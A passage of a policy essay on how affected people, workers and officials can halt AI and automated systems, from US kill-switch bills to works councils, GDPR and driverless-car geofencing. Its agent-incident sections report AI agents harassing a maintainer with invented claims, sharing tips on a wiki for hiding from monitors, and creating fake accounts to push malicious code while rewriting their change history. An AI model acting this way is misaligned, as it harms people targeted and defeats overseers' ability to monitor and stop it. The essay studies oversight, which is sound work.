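Only the company can contest an order. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. It must tell users how the order may affect them, but under the bill users have no way to object, and people harmed by the system have no way to request an order. The bill also sets no rule for restarting a system and no date on which an order expires.

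The FRONTIER Act is drafted more carefully on this last point. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the version introduced in July, under which the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. Independent auditors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, which would let them trigger a review.

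| Bill | Who could order a halt | Ground | What people harmed by the model would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Nothing directly |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident | Nothing directly, since federal and state attorneys general enforce it |
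| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger | A claim against the developer for a model's unintended actions |

The stated reason for the SAFE AI Act comes from a sponsor's statement in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the Act's emergency orders would become available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. They also describe a fourth bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

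None of these bills has passed. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January because otherwise he will have to start again.

Two other proposals would help people sue. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026), and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the bill as a way to seek damages. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would let individuals sue when an algorithm violates their rights under the act (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

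The threat of a claim for damages might make an operator stop sooner, although the claim itself doesn't halt anything. The landlord in the earlier example waited too long because he expected to pay only a tenth of the damage. But the CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act target developers, so they would change his behaviour only if the developer passed the cost on to him or got him to be more cautious.

### French works councils

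French employers must consult the works council before introducing new technology. On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended several AI tools because the employer had started using them before the consultation was over. The company argued that this was only a pilot, but the judge found that employees were already using the tools, at least in part, so the company had begun to introduce them. The suspension was to last until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for breaches.

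This halt came at the request of affected people, but it is limited. A French works council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it brings in an expert. If it gives none by then, the law treats its opinion as negative. The employer can then switch the tools on anyway, because the opinion isn't binding. The council gains time and information, and perhaps some concessions from an employer in a hurry.

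The time limit also keeps the power from becoming a veto. A council that wanted payment for its consent could hold out for a couple of months at most, so it would have much less bargaining power than the car park owners in the anticommons model.

In July 2025 a court in Créteil also suspended AI tools until the employer had consulted its council, but other French rulings have gone against employees. The reasoning in employers' favor goes back at least to 2018, when France's highest civil court ruled on a bank's use of IBM's Watson software to help its customer advisers with email. The employees' health and safety committee wanted an expert to study the effects, but the court agreed with the bank that no study was needed because the software would change working conditions only slightly.

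Much therefore depends on whether a judge considers the software a new technology, as the council has reason to argue, or a test or minor update, as the employer has reason to argue. An AI feature added overnight to a program the staff have used for years could plausibly count as a minor update or a new technology.

### German works councils

German works councils have a stronger power. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and risks an injunction ordering it to stop if it goes ahead without one. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board is a full adjudicator because neither side controls it and its decision replaces the missing agreement.

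However, a works council's power to stop software depends on whether the employer can use it to monitor employees, which may have little to do with how harmful the software is. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's request to stop a manufacturer from allowing ChatGPT at work. Employees used it voluntarily, through a web browser and with private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed. Without monitoring, the employer didn't need the council's agreement, even if the chatbot gave bad advice.

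A bank's works council might therefore block a program that counts advisers' keystrokes but have no say over one that wrongly rejects customers' loan applications. Customers don't elect the council, which represents employees and protects customers only when the two groups' interests coincide.

### Couriers and drivers

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with people who take orders from an app, such as food couriers. Governments had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Until a country does so, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

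Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand a written reason and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The platform must also evaluate its automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If it finds that a system carries a high risk of discrimination or has infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent this in future, which may include dropping the system.

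For the courier, this only triggers a review. Her account can stay closed while the platform reviews it, so if she earns €80 a day and works five days a week, she may lose €800 during a two-week wait. A stop right would keep the account open during the review unless there was evidence that she endangered customers.

### Software that harms people slowly

The courier's loss starts the day her account closes. Other automated systems wear people down over months, for example by setting a warehouse pace that few workers' backs can withstand. The Australian state of New South Wales passed a law on such systems in February 2026. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which is broad enough to include most office software.

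Employers in New South Wales will have to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that digital work systems don't put workers' health and safety at risk. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version the lower house passed, requires them to consider whether software that allocates work leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

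The law also gives union officials with an entry permit a new power to require the employer to help them access and inspect the software if they suspect a breach of safety law. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, and they can't switch the software off. In April 2026 this power was not yet in force, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. Only the provisions on guidelines for inspections were. The regulator must consult the public on the guidelines before publishing them, and the power can't start until at least a month after publication.

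Trained safety representatives in New South Wales can already stop work over a serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard. A representative could plausibly use this power against a delivery app whose schedule drivers can meet only by speeding that afternoon. It is harder to use against software that sets the pace of warehouse work, because the risk is spread over many shifts. If that pace raises a worker's chance of a back injury from 5% to 15% a year, and the worker does 220 shifts a year, each shift adds about one chance in 2,200. Few people would call that a serious risk for a single shift.

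The representative does have an argument, because the law requires the exposure to be imminent but doesn't specify how soon the injury must follow. A worker who breathes asbestos today may not fall ill for thirty years, but is exposed now. A court might accept the same reasoning for a punishing work rate, though it would still have to find the risk serious. Sweden's power to halt work would present much the same difficulty, because it requires an immediate and serious danger.

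Even a successful stop would halt people's work but not the algorithm, so the warehouse software would keep assigning parcels to workers who had stopped. For harm that develops slowly, the provisional improvement notice may work better. It lets a trained Australian representative require an employer to fix a breach by a set date, without having to claim that the danger is immediate. The employer can ask an inspector to review the notice.

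### The Millennium health record

The clearest case of employees getting a large software system halted is from the Swedish region of Västra Götaland, which began using Millennium, a health record system made by the American company Oracle, in November 2024. According to heise online's *Scrapping the millennium*, basic functions didn't work and some departments fell back on pen and paper. The region returned to its old systems after three days, amid massive protests from staff who believed patients were no longer safe. The case involved no AI, and the staff apparently had no formal right to stop the system.

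Neither heise online nor *Verksamhetsberättelse Sektion SÄS VGLF 2025*, a report by the local doctors' union, Västra Götalands läkarförening, mentions a safety representative ordering a stop. The region's management presumably made the decision, under pressure from people it needed to run a hospital.

The union did use a formal power, the right to ask the Swedish Work Environment Authority for a ruling. Inspectors visited the hospital in December 2024 and again in the spring, after the old systems had come back. They criticised how the hospital managed its working environment. Their order, backed by a financial penalty, required the hospital to make sure employees knew how it organised crisis support, but did not rule on the software.

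Protest worked faster than the formal procedure here, but its success depends on who is protesting. Hundreds of doctors who refuse to trust a health record are hard to overrule, while a single patient whose prescription disappeared from the screen could have complained just as loudly without any effect.

This halt was also relatively easy because it came three days after the launch, when the hospital could still safely return to its old systems. After a year, most of the recent records would have existed only in Millennium, and switching it off might have been more dangerous than keeping it. Keeping the old system ready for a few months makes later stops much safer, though the operator has to pay for both systems.

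It is unclear how much the halt cost. The project had cost about €500 million by then, but that figure covers years of work on a system the region bought in 2018, and the region would have spent most of it anyway. The halt itself must have taken up staff time and wasted training. The union also describes a loss of trust. Many of those who worked on the introduction are reluctant to take part in another one, and doctors ask why managers would listen now if they didn't listen before.

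Later events suggest that the stop was justified. Another Swedish region, Skåne, postponed its launch, and in November 2025 a working group advised Västra Götaland's politicians to abandon Millennium and buy a set of smaller systems. But a KPMG audit also blamed poor preparation and a lack of leadership, so a better-run launch of the same software might have gone differently.

### What one person can demand

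Outside the workplace, Europeans' nearest thing to a stop right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives each person two relevant powers over data about herself:

- **Restriction.** If she disputes that the data are accurate, the organisation must stop using them, apart from storing them, while it checks.
- **Objection.** If the organisation relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task, she can object for reasons to do with her situation. It must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. She can demand restriction while it works out the answer.

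On paper, this is very close to what the tenant needs. If she lived in an EU country, she could write that the ledger was wrong, and the landlord would have to stop using her entry until he had checked it. The stop would cover only her case, so her neighbours' repairs wouldn't suffer. If she filed an objection, the landlord would also have to justify carrying on, as he would under a stop right.

But both powers have an exception that lets an organisation keep using disputed data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. A landlord would argue that a notice to quit falls under this exception, and he might well be right. The exception makes sense, since otherwise any debtor could block a lawsuit by disputing the bill, but it also removes the protection when a mistaken ledger does the most harm.

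The process can also be too slow. The organisation must respond without undue delay and within a month, which it can extend by two months if a request is complex. If it refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. A two-week notice will probably expire before any of these steps is finished. The right is most useful against an operator that obeys the law promptly, but that operator would probably have checked the ledger anyway.

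The regulation also limits decisions that software makes entirely by itself when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Even where it permits such a decision, a person can often insist that a human review it, but this review also comes after the decision. A landlord can avoid the rule by having an employee make a genuine decision on each notice. If the employee merely clicks "approve" on two hundred notices, the tenant could argue that the software made the decision, but she would first have to find out that the employee had approved them this way.

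All of these rights depend on personal data. If a delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp, the person who can't get past may have no data in the system whose use they could object to.

### Asking a judge for an injunction

A court can issue an injunction against almost any kind of software, but the person asking for one has a lot to prove first. To get one before trial in an American court, she must usually show that she is likely to win, that she would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order is fair to the other side and in the public interest. The court may also require her to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

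The legal expense is far out of proportion to one mistaken notice. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs 20 hours, the tenant would spend $6,000 to obtain a pause that costs the landlord $200. She would do better to wait for the eviction hearing and bring her receipt.

Injunctions make more sense when many people share a problem and someone else pays the lawyers. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Some of them lost a large part of their care. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several of them, and a judge blocked the algorithm temporarily in 2017 and permanently in May 2018. The judge found that the state hadn't properly notified the public before adopting the rule.

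The permanent order came more than two years after the cuts began. Extra hours later can't make up for missed care when a person can't get out of bed without help, so the final judgment could do little about the care she had already lost.

The Dutch government lost a comparable case over SyRI, a system that combined records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued in 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't see how the system worked. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

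Neither case required the court to find that the algorithm made more mistakes than the people it replaced or assisted. This makes such cases winnable, because an outsider can prove that she received no notice much more easily than she can prove an error rate. But an agency can often fix a legal fault without improving the software, so a state that publishes its rule correctly may be free to use the same algorithm. A good system may also be shut down for months because someone forgot a consultation, which would be a lawful stop but a false one if judged by hazard alone.

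### Disputes that nobody records

Counting court victories is a poor way to judge how well affected people can halt software, because most disputes never reach a judge and those that do aren't typical. Operators with weak cases often give in early to avoid publicity, and affected people with little money often give up.

Court records don't show how often people who demand a halt get one, because they leave out disputes that never reach court. Suppose people demand a halt in 200 disputes, 50 go to court, and the court orders a halt in 20 of them. The published success rate is 40%. If the operators in the other 150 disputes quietly switched the software off, people got a halt in 170 cases, or 85%. If those operators all ignored the demand until the other side gave up, the true rate is 10%.

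A dispute in Houston shows how easily a successful challenge could go unnoticed. The city's schools used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial because teachers had no way to check their scores. The district settled a few months later and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. If the district had settled before the judge ruled, few people outside Houston would have heard of the case.

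The same gap affects Sweden's count of disputed stops and Perez's count of court-ordered ones. Successful cases also tend to have the backing of an organisation, such as a works council, union or legal aid office, that can pay for a lawsuit and survive a loss. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what a tenant could achieve alone.

The Nanterre case shows that a court can suspend AI tools at the request of the people who work with them, and the Millennium case shows that a hospital can go back to its old records after three days. To find out how often such halts happen, operators would have to log each demand for a halt, how long they took to answer it and what they did. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to Congress on the government's own orders, but it wouldn't require companies to count the requests they turned down.

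## Incidents with AI agents: whether an outsider can stop one today

For most of a week in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh could not ask the operator of an AI agent to halt it, because he didn't know who the operator was. Even if operators had logged every demand for a halt, his would have been missing during that time. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. He had rejected a code change from the agent, called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who can show that they understand the changes. The agent then researched him online and published an 1,100-word attack that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

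### An agent nobody claimed

The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on its own. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), his account of the attack, Shambaugh pointed out that OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and that no central actor could shut the agents down. He could reply to the agent on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers share code, or write to GitHub's staff. He had no way to reach its owner, so he asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

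According to GitHub activity data that Shambaugh analysed on The Shamblog, the agent published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour run and kept working for the remaining 51. In that time it posted an apology but left the attack online. It also kept offering code to other projects, whose maintainers might also have rejected the code.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days and had left the agent running throughout. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that they usually sent the agent messages of five to ten words. When it reported that people were criticising the attack, they replied, "you should act more professional". On The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human wrote the attack while posing as an agent. He would have had nobody to ask for a halt in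 any of these cases.

Once Shambaugh could reach the operator, he asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The operator deleted the virtual machine and the server it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The agent stopped because its operator agreed to stop it, and an operator who refused could have kept it running.

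Deleting the machine probably also destroyed the best evidence of what had happened. Shambaugh had asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve a public record. A freeze that cut off the agent's access but kept its files would have been a better safe state.

Stopping the agent also did not undo the harm. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to the attack.

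### Deleting pages on a German wiki

OpenAI is much easier to find than an anonymous hobbyist, but that didn't help the moderators of DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used it as a private message board for roughly two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were working on a test of web research and had discovered they could write to public wikis as well as read them.

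The moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround to a backup page. According to Fortune, the agents tried to carry on and to hide from the people limiting their communications.

OpenAI probably ended the activity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, notes that OpenAI addresses visited the wiki right before all activity stopped, and concludes that the company knew about it. OpenAI did not disclose the incident. Nobody outside the company noticed the activity until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

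The moderators had some clues about whom to contact. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, though anyone can choose such a name. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but these addresses identify Microsoft, not the customer renting its computers.

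The moderators also saw only part of the activity. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. On a single wiki, about 30 strange edits look like ordinary vandalism, and locking the wiki would have protected only that site. Volunteer researchers had to work out the rest of the activity, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they kept finding new sites.

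### Stopping a bot on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has had automated editors, or bots, for more than twenty years, and it doesn't rely on their operators to stop them. An operator has to disclose a bot and get the community's approval before running it. The bot then edits from its own account, whose page names the operator.

That page often displays a large red shut-off button. For many bots, the button opens the account-blocking form used by administrators, experienced volunteers chosen by other editors. Other editors have to report the bot and wait for an administrator to act. Some bots instead regularly check a page that ordinary editors can change, and stop if it no longer contains the instruction to run.

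Some bots also pause when anyone leaves a message on their talk page, the discussion page attached to the account. An editor who sees a bot putting the wrong date into articles can halt it by describing the mistake there. This comes close to a stop right for everyone affected, but it works only if the operator has programmed the bot to check for messages.

Wikipedia's servers reject edits from a blocked account, so a block works whatever the bot's software does. To restart the bot, its operator must convince an administrator that the fault is gone. A mistaken block does little harm because it only delays the bot's work. Editors can reverse the bot's earlier changes from the page history.

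AI agents fit this arrangement badly because their operators may not ask for approval. Wikipedia indefinitely blocked one called TomWikiAssist for making large-scale edits with unapproved scripts. The block kept it from editing, but it then complained about its treatment on its own blog and on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, told reporters that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo. In March 2026 Wikipedia also banned using language models to write or rewrite articles.

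Jacobs called the ban an overreaction. He objected that editors had tried to identify him and to use a "killswitch" on his agent, a piece of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue when they read it. Commenters on The Shamblog said people had posted the same text all over MJ Rathbun's GitHub pages.

This improvised stop right has serious flaws. It does nothing to an agent running on another company's model, and it affects every Claude model that reads the page, whoever is using it. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his own case, they often broke off the conversation. He blamed safety filters, but two commenters thought the more likely cause was the text strangers had posted to stop the agent that attacked him.

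Wikipedia's rules also don't help until somebody notices the bot. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit its pages earlier that year without disclosure or approval. Some of these edits were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation could have blocked the accounts as soon as it knew about them.

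### Clearing driverless cars from a fire

California gives emergency services a similar power over driverless cars. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of the cars interfering with its work, for instance by stopping in front of a fire engine. The state passed AB 1777 the following year, and the law's main requirements took effect on 1 July 2026.

Companies must now staff a telephone line for emergency services and equip each car so that a firefighter standing beside it can talk to a remote employee. Emergency officials can also send a geofencing message that marks an area on a map. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The company does not judge whether the fire is serious enough. Its cars keep carrying passengers everywhere else.

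A car moving at 25 miles an hour covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes. The message is therefore useful for keeping cars out of a street that will be closed for an hour, but too slow to stop a car about to drive over a hose. A firefighter has to stop that car on the spot.

The power works because California requires companies to get a permit before putting driverless cars on the road, so every car has a known operator with a number to call. The power is also limited to officials. A wheelchair user who finds a driverless car blocking a ramp can call the company, but the company has no duty to move the car within two minutes.

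California doesn't seem to publish how often officials send geofencing messages or how quickly the cars comply, so it is too early to say how well this works. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, the largest operator, stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation faster than remote staff could answer them. An emergency line could fall behind in the same way, because a disaster big enough to fill the streets with stalled cars also makes many people call at once.

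### From an objection to a halt

Outside such arrangements, a person who wants an agent stopped has to recognise that an agent acted, identify it, find its operator and reach something that can halt it. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, one request in 16 succeeds. Making one step certain would raise that to one in eight. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, about two requests in three would succeed.

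Outsiders get stuck at different steps in different cases. Shambaugh knew at once which agent he was dealing with but couldn't find its operator. Laura Mack, the tenant in Raleigh, knew who her landlord was but didn't know that software had written the emails.

#### Recognising an agent

An AI agent can look like several people. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models' hacking ability when some began acting against real people outside the test. The worst case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, according to AISI (2026). The attempt lasted 34 hours (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026), and the agent rewrote the recorded history of its changes when challenged. It also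 told the maintainer, "I don’t think your warning is fair" (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026).

AISI found that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The maintainer could refuse the code, but the fake accounts were unlikely to lead anyone to AISI, a British government institute. Fake accounts also undermine any rule that requires two people to agree to a stop or restart, since one agent can pose as both.

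The simplest remedy is for agents to disclose what they are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most agents don't do so by default, and that only one of its 30 agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically. Such a signature lets a website confirm where a visitor comes from, but it helps only with operators who want people to recognise their agents. To keep out other operators' agents, a site can refuse unsigned visitors, but then it also turns away some humans.

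#### Identifying it

A username identifies an account, which an agent can abandon. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as each running copy of the rent agent. People who deal with an instance could see its identifier and use it to look up information about the instance, including past incidents. A tenant could then report the exact instance that sent her notice, even if the landlord ran ten instances under the same name.

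Websites would have a reason to require agent identifiers if these made troublemakers easier to deal with, and operators would then need the identifiers to get access. No such scheme is in general use yet. Some companies keep identity records for the agents they run, but outsiders can't search them.

#### Finding the operator

An identifier is of little use unless it leads to somebody. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for tying an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. A registry could store these links together with a contact who is required to respond.

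Something similar already exists for network addresses. Public registers list a contact for reporting abuse from each block of addresses. DseWiki's moderators could have used them to reach Microsoft, which would have had to identify the customer behind the edits and decide whether to pass on the complaint. The registers set no deadline for doing so.

Shambaugh wants rules on AI identification, operator liability and the tracing of owners, and he wants platforms to be obliged to enforce them. But a public list of owners could lead to a witch hunt. Shambaugh found clues to the location and demographic of MJ Rathbun's operator and withheld them for that reason. A registry could avoid this by forwarding requests to the operator and revealing the operator's name only to a court. It would also have to act when the operator didn't reply, since the operator's silence was the problem in this case.

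#### Reaching something that can halt it

Several parties could have interrupted MJ Rathbun without its operator's help, each with a different effect.

| Who acts | What stops | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code submissions, comments and the agent's blog, which GitHub hosted | Work through accounts on other sites |
| A model provider | Requests to that company's models | The agent, using another company's model |
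| The company renting out the server | Everything on that server | A copy started elsewhere |
| The operator | The agent and all copies under the operator's control | Copies that other people have made |

Shambaugh's statement that no central actor can shut these agents down is therefore correct but somewhat too gloomy. An agent needs an account to publish code on GitHub, and losing that account would have ended most of what made this one a nuisance. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) makes the related suggestion that the companies supplying computing power and tools could help oversee agents that individuals run themselves.

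Model providers are less able to stop an agent than they might seem. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A provider that received Shambaugh's complaint might have found only a few harmless-looking requests in its logs.

An agent can also keep acting elsewhere after an account is closed. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a man who says Meta shut his accounts because it had detected his AI. He says the agent then set up emails to members of Congress and filed a lawsuit against Meta. In a friendlier case, an operator retired an agent's public accounts in December 2026. The farewell post, *Closing this account* (Foma, 2026), says "The work doesn't stop" and explains that the agent will keep working out of public view.

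Models do not always comply with instructions to stop, so stopping one should rely on controls outside the model, over its credentials and computing resources. An agent's credential is usually a token, a string of characters that lets it into one service without the owner's password. The service can revoke the token, which makes the agent's next request fail. Tokens can also expire on their own. If each one lasts 15 minutes and the service stops renewing them after an objection, the agent loses access within 15 minutes, even if nobody knows where it is running.

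This technology is old and widely used, but only account owners can use it. The tenant can't revoke the token that lets her landlord's agent into the email system. Some operators may also have trouble stopping their agents, whatever the law requires of them. The AI Agent Index found no documented way to stop four developers' agents, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze. On some business platforms, a company could only stop all agents at once or withdraw them from use, so pausing one tenant's case would mean halting everyone's.

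### Copies and helpers

Shutting down one machine doesn't guarantee that an AI agent has stopped, because its model, files and tokens can exist in many places. MJ Rathbun's personality was a plain text file of about a page, which its operator later published. Anyone can now start another agent with the same instructions, even if the original server is deleted.

Stopping the running program may not stop even the original agent. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to create scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for replies and looking for new projects. If somebody had ended its current session, the next reminder could have started it again, so a complete halt has to stop the scheduled reminders too.

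Agents can also delegate work. A rent agent might start one helper, or sub-agent, to read the ledger and another to write to tenants. If the helpers have their own tokens, they can still carry out their instructions after the main agent is halted, and they may no longer have anything to report to. One solution is to derive each helper's token from the main agent's token, so that revoking the main agent's token cancels the others. This works inside one company's system, but it is harder when a helper belongs to another firm, such as a courier that delivers the notices, because each service has to receive the cancellation and enforce it.

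The agents on DseWiki were even harder to stop, because there were thousands of them and they shared advice. Blocking one account would not have stopped the rest, and when moderators removed their pages, one agent could tell all the others how to carry on by posting a message on a backup page. Only OpenAI, which ran the test, could have stopped them all at once.

### Half-finished jobs

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose the rent agent is moving a plumber's visit from Tuesday to Thursday, and someone stops it after it has canceled Tuesday but before it has booked Thursday. The tenant now has a leak and no plumber, although both the agent's plan and the decision to stop it may have been reasonable.

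The more cases a stop covers, the more likely it is to leave one half-finished. If an agent is handling 50 cases and each spends 5% of its time between two steps that belong together, halting the whole agent will leave at least one case half-finished 92% of the time, compared with 5% for halting a single tenant's case.

Databases solve this problem by treating linked steps as one, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent that deals with a plumber, a bank and a court can't do that, because no single system controls all three. Programmers instead pair each step with another that reverses it. If the Thursday booking never happens, the system tries to rebook the Tuesday visit. Chan, Wei and colleagues call such tools rollbacks and include them among the infrastructure that agents need.

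But the plumber may have given Tuesday to someone else by then, and withdrawing a notice to quit doesn't undo the tenant's having read it. The order of the steps therefore matters. If an agent books Thursday before it cancels Tuesday, it can stop at any point, and the worst outcome is two appointments.

If the order of two steps can't be changed, the system could let an agent that has started the first step finish both before stopping it, as Toyota's assembly line stops at a fixed position. This needs a short time limit set outside the agent, or the agent could keep going by always having one more step to finish. But if the second step is the harmful one, such as paying a tenant's deposit to the wrong person, the agent should stop at once and leave a human to sort out the rest.

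## A stop right for AI agents, worked through with numbers

Deciding which of two linked steps an agent should take first, or what a stop should leave running, is easier before the agent starts work. Suppose a letting company, which manages rented homes for their owners, has 5,000 tenants and leaves an AI agent to order repairs, chase rent and issue notices. RealPage's *Best Use Cases for AI in Property Management in 2026* advertises a similar agent that helps with payment workflows and prepares notices, while the landlord's staff keep control of decisions. The agent in this example also sends the notices itself.

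### The rules

Every tenant may stop the agent's work on her own case. A relative or adviser she has authorised may also stop it, because isolated and disabled patients found Martha's Rule harder to use than others did.

She has to name a fact she thinks is wrong, such as a missing payment, or say what harm the next step would do before anyone could check it. She doesn't have to prove either, but she can't stop the agent just because she thinks the rent is too high.

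The stop covers rent demands, notices and court filings in her case. It binds the company's employees as well as the agent, because people carried out Laura Mack's eviction.

The company extends every deadline it has set for her by the length of the stop. Meanwhile, her repairs go ahead and she can still pay rent. If the stop comes between two linked steps, the agent, like Toyota's line, finishes the second step before stopping, unless that step is the harmful one.

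A responder at the company who can see and correct the ledger must answer within four hours, day or night. If nobody answers, the stop stays in force, as with the railway charges of 1898.

If the responder rejects the objection and the tenant disagrees, an adjudicator from outside the company decides by the end of the next working day, about as fast as Swedish inspectors do. The stop holds until then. England is setting up an ombudsman that private landlords will have to join, according to the *English Housing Survey 2024 to 2025* (2026), but ombudsmen seldom decide cases in a day. So the company would probably have to pay for a separate panel and let somebody else choose its members.

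Work on the case resumes when the responder corrects the error, or when the tenant or the adjudicator accepts that there was no error. The responder writes down what she checked, as American rig operators must before a restart.

If the company evicts someone or refuses to renew a lease within a year after a stop, it has to show that it had another reason. This rule is borrowed from Norway's protection for workers who report dangers. There is no penalty for an honest mistake or for not using the right.

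Finally, the company publishes a log of every stop, without names. Each entry gives the type of action, the time taken to answer, the outcome and the cause. The log includes stops that the company accepts at once, which Sweden's figures leave out.

The protection from reprisal is probably the hardest of these rules to get right. Among private renters in England who considered complaining but didn't, 23% feared retaliation and 14% worried that the landlord wouldn't renew their tenancy, according to the *English Housing Survey 2024 to 2025*. In a 2023 poll for the housing charity Shelter, reported in its *Private renters who complain about disrepair*, 21% of renters who had complained in the previous three years had also faced eviction or the threat of it, more than twice the share among those who hadn't complained. The poll doesn't show which came first, and bad landlords both give tenants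 more to complain about and issue more eviction notices. Both surveys also predate May 2026, when England abolished evictions without a stated reason. That should make retaliation harder, but a landlord can still look for a reason to evict a tenant who complains.

### What mistaken requests would cost

If each tenant makes one mistaken request every two years, independently of the others and at any hour, the company receives 2,500 a year, or 6.8 a day.

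The assumed rate of 500 stops per 1,000, all of them mistaken, is cautious. Housing Today's *Formal complaints saw 25% monthly increase with 98% resolved within target timescales* (2026) reports that the median English social landlord recorded 53.5 formal complaints per 1,000 homes in 2024/25. Based on what tenants told surveyors, the figure would have been 261. But pressing a button takes less effort than writing a formal complaint, so complaint rates may understate how often people would press it.

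If every request halted the whole agent for four hours, the agent would run only when nobody had made a request in the previous four hours. On average 1.14 requests arrive in that time, so the chance of none is e^(−1.14), or 32%. The agent would be down about 68% of the time.

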